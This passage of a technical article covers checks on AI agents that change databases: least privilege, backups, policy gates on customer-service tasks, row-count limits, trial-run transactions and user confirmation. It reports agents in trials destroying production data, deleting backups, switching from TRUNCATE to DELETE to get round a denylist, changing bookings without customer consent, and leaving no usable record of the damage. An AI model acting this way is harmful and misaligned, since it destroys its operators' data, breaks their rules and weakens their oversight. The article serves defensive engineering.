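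On Valkey and Kafka, least privilege removed the operations that had caused most of the damage. Valkey numbers its databases, and every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put production. In two tasks about cleaning up or resetting staging, agents permanently destroyed production data in 42 of 72 trials. The same two tasks caused no permanent loss of protected rows on the other eight systems. In 23 of the 42 trials, the agent emptied the database it was connected to without first switching to staging in database 1. Opening the agent's connections in staging by default would have saved production in those trials. But in another 15 trials the agent used a command that empties every database, so an organisation also has to withhold that command from the agent's account.

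The models were small, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the study included no frontier models or commercial agents. Larger models would probably write fewer careless statements, but size alone may not solve the problem. The largest model tested, with 35 billion parameters, handled the databases more competently than the smaller ones but lost data about as often. Kaya and colleagues also cite SABER, a test of coding agents in which every model took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases, and the rate changed little between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters.

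The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 432 trials on each system were reworded and repeated versions of only 12 tasks, and repeats almost always had the same outcome. At the task level, none of the differences in original rows was statistically significant. The explanation for these differences is more convincing than the percentages, since giving an agent permission to delete rows can't stop it from deleting them.

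In one easy case, instructions alone were enough. When the prompt announced a freeze on changes and asked only for a count of cancelled orders, no agent wrote any data in 612 trials.

### What backups recovered

For the scripted mistakes, Kaya and colleagues also set up the minimum backup that each vendor documents. PostgreSQL had a full copy and a continuous log of later changes. MySQL and MariaDB had an export of the application's data and a similar log, and SQLite had a copy of the database file.

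Across the four databases, 68 scripted mistakes caused permanent loss without a backup, and none did with one. The backups recovered the data lost to the mistakes that neither least privilege nor the denylist had stopped, including the staging clean-up run on production.

That result shows that the vendors' instructions work, but recovery is harder in a live shop. The researchers took each backup just before the mistake, and nobody placed an order in between. A live shop that restores its database to the moment before a deletion also has to recover the orders that arrived afterwards. If it has only a copy of the database file, as on SQLite, it loses everything added since the copy was made. On MySQL and MariaDB, one scripted mistake created an administrator account that survived the restore, so someone should also check the list of accounts.

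Some databases automatically keep a copy of deleted data. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and these snapshots allowed 82 of 83 losses in the agent trials to be reversed. The exception was an `UPDATE`, for which Cassandra takes no snapshot. ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which helps only if someone notices the loss within that time.

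A backup that the agent can delete offers much less protection. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the default accounts, the agent destroyed only the backup copy beside the original. Most of these trials came from a task that asked the agent to remove everything except five named tables. The backup wasn't one of the five, so the agent was following its instructions when it deleted it.

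Restoring the right data also requires knowing what changed, and an agent's report is an unreliable record of that. In at least 149 of 739 trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns first. Comparing the database with its earlier state is more reliable.

### Customer service under written rules

A database role can't express a rule such as "ask the customer before changing a booking". The best evidence on such rules comes from the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, where nobody attacks the agents. Yu and colleagues ran its airline and retail tasks with NOMOS, which compiles a written policy into rules on tool calls. They counted violations by replaying the conversations against a separate set of hand-written rules, so that NOMOS wasn't judged by its own rules.

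| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls changing data that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" can cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Conversations that succeeded | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Conversations that succeeded without breaking a rule | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

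Much of the airline reduction came from rejecting changes the customer had not agreed to. Under the more lenient reading of that requirement in the second row, the reduction is smaller but still large. Just over half of the 40 violations that remained in retail were of two clauses that NOMOS had failed to turn into rules.

The gate didn't clearly change the overall success rate in either setting. In the airline setting, the success rate rose by 8.4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 18.0. Agents became more consistent, and the chance that three attempts at the same airline task would all succeed rose from 23% to 37%. In retail, the success rate fell slightly, which could be due to chance. The benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database, so it also counted 52 retail conversations without a gate as successes even though the agent broke a rule.

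That way of scoring can also make a strict gate look better than it is. Yu and colleagues repeated the airline tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, and success rose from 22.8% without the gate to 46.8% with it. But with the gate on, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. At least 89 of its 117 successes therefore involved no change, so even a gate that refused every change would have scored reasonably well on these tasks. In retail with the original model, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, so the drop in violations there is more informative.

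Yu and colleagues also cite a result for FORGE, the system that checks Datalog rules against an agent's history. It raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90, but on only six selected tasks. Palumbo and colleagues, who built FORGE, tested it on all 164 airline and retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini lost 1.5.

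These models were far more capable than the ones in the database study, but they still made mistakes. FORGE blocked at least one call in about a tenth of conversations. Some of these calls would have added bags the customer hadn't asked for or sent refunds to the wrong place. The agent usually recovered, completing the task in 76.5% of the airline conversations with a blocked call and 82.4% of those in retail. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked a model's calls at least once, that model's success rate rose from 38.6% without the gate to 69.7% with it. On the other airline tasks, the success rate was 84.8% with or without the gate.

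### A valid query with the wrong rows

The gates in these studies compare an action with a rule, and some mistakes break no rule. Let $R(q, D)$ be the set of rows that statement $q$ deletes from database $D$, and let $I$ be the set that the user wanted to delete. The statement is right only if

$$R(q, D) = I.$$

A gate that examines the text has access to $q$, but not to $D$ or $I$. It can check that $q$ is valid SQL, uses permitted tables and has a condition. In the staging clean-up, the statement was fine but $D$ was the wrong database. In the case of the five-table list, the user's own request described the wrong set.

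In another example, the revenue report failed because Kaya and colleagues had added five orders with negative totals. In at least 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted production orders while trying to fix the report. A statement such as `DELETE FROM orders WHERE total < 0` is valid, authorised and precise, and it gets the report working again, but it deletes business records that someone should have corrected instead.

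A gate can get more information about $R(q, D)$ by querying the live database. The gates in the database study didn't do this, so the argument for it is based mainly on how databases work.

Suppose that an employee asks the invented shop's assistant to remove the test orders. The model notices that test orders have a total of zero and writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test' OR total = 0;
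```

The shop has 200,000 orders in PostgreSQL. All 40 test orders have a total of zero, and so do 1,960 real orders that customers paid for entirely with vouchers. The statement would therefore delete all 2,000. The shop's gate allows an agent to delete at most 100 rows without further checks.

### Estimating the number of rows

PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows how the database would run a statement and how many rows it expects to find, without running it. The estimate comes from stored statistics about the table. If $n$ is the number of rows, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares that match each condition, the estimate for two conditions joined by `OR` is

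$$n\,(s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2) = 200{,}000 \times (0.0002 + 0.01 - 0.000002) \approx 2{,}040.$$

The formula assumes that the two conditions are independent, but in this table every test order also has a total of zero, so the true number is 2,000. The gate stops the statement either way, because both numbers are far above 100.

Old statistics are a bigger problem. Suppose the shop launched its vouchers this morning, and the statistics date from last night, when only the 40 test orders had a total of zero. Both shares are then 0.0002, the estimate is about 80, and the gate allows the deletion. By default, PostgreSQL waits until roughly a tenth of a table has changed before updating its statistics, so 1,960 new orders wouldn't trigger an update.

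The gate could count the matching rows instead, which is exact but takes longer on a large table. It should also write the `EXPLAIN` command itself, because `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement. If the agent could send any command starting with `EXPLAIN`, it could delete the orders.

### A trial run with a row limit

A *transaction* groups changes so that the database can keep them all or undo them all. The gate can run the deletion in a transaction and look at the result before making it permanent:

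```
begin a transaction
run the DELETE
if it deleted more than 100 rows: roll back and refuse
otherwise: commit
```

The database reports 2,000 deleted rows, so the gate rolls back the deletion. Old statistics make no difference because this is the real count. If the number had been acceptable, the gate would have committed the same deletion it had just counted, so no other change could have come between the count and the deletion.

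The limit has to reject the whole statement, not just cap the number of rows deleted. In MySQL, `DELETE ... LIMIT 100` would remove 100 of the 2,000 orders and report success. The gate also needs to count rows in related tables, because PostgreSQL's row count leaves out order lines that it deletes automatically along with their orders. The limit should apply to the whole task, because an agent that can't delete 2,000 rows at once may well try 20 batches of 100, just as some agents in the database study switched from `TRUNCATE` to `DELETE`.

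During a trial run, the database locks the deleted rows until the transaction ends, so a customer who tries to change one of those orders has to wait. The wait could last minutes if the deletion covers millions of rows, so the gate should set a time limit.

### When rollback doesn't help

Rollback reverses only changes inside the database. Suppose deleting an order triggers a call to the courier to cancel its delivery. During the trial run, the courier receives cancellations for the real orders. The rollback restores the orders, but the parcels don't go out.

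Some statements can't be tried and then rolled back. MySQL and MariaDB commit the current transaction before they drop a table. If the agent had proposed `DROP TABLE orders` on either of them, the trial run would have destroyed the table and the rollback would not have restored it. When Kaya and colleagues included this among their scripted mistakes, MySQL and MariaDB lost the table, while PostgreSQL and SQLite restored it. PostgreSQL has limits too. For example, it doesn't allow dropping a whole database inside a transaction. ClickHouse can't roll back the bulk changes it calls mutations once it has accepted them.

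The gate should therefore use trial runs only for ordinary inserts, updates and deletes, on tables where a change has no outside effects. It can try other statements on a separate copy of the database, as long as that copy isn't connected to the courier.

Rollback also doesn't help after the commit. If the mistaken deletion had matched only 60 orders, the gate would have committed it, and the shop would have had to restore the orders from its backup.

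### Showing the user the rows

Only the user knows which rows they meant, so the remaining check is to ask them. *AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a database assistant that does this before any command that changes data. The agent writes a plan with warnings about the consequences and waits for the user to type something like "yes". It asks twice for `DROP` and `TRUNCATE`. The tests don't show whether this catches mistakes, because the simulated user always approved.

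A plan in words may not help with the voucher orders. The model believes it is removing test orders, so its plan will probably say so. That is what the employee asked for, and the employee will agree. The gate should instead build the message from the database:

| Server | Status | Orders to delete | Newest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| production | test | 40 | 3 November |
| production | paid | 1,960 | today |

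The employee can now see the mistake without reading any SQL. Grouping the rows works better than showing the first ten, which could all be test orders if the shop created those first. Showing the server's name gives the user a chance to notice that a staging clean-up is about to run on production, the mistake that got past both the denylist and least privilege. The name must come from the gate's own connection, not from the agent.

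The gate shouldn't keep the transaction open while it waits for approval, since the employee might be away. It can roll back, save the order numbers and, once the employee approves, delete only those orders, provided their status hasn't changed. It should also request approval rarely, for example only when a deletion includes orders that aren't tests, so that people keep reading the messages. If an agent works overnight when nobody is available to approve, its gate has to refuse those deletions.

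Here is how the three checks would handle the voucher orders and two other mistakes:

| Statement | Row estimate | Trial run | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion above, current statistics | stops it at 2,040 | stops it at 2,000 | shows 1,960 paid orders |
| The same deletion, old statistics | allows it at 80 | stops it at 2,000 | shows 1,960 paid orders |
| `DROP TABLE orders` on MySQL | gives no estimate | destroys the table | shows all 200,000 orders, if the gate counts them first |
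| Deleting five orders with negative totals | allows it | allows it | shows five paid orders |

In the last case, the user may still say yes, because all they asked for was a report that works.
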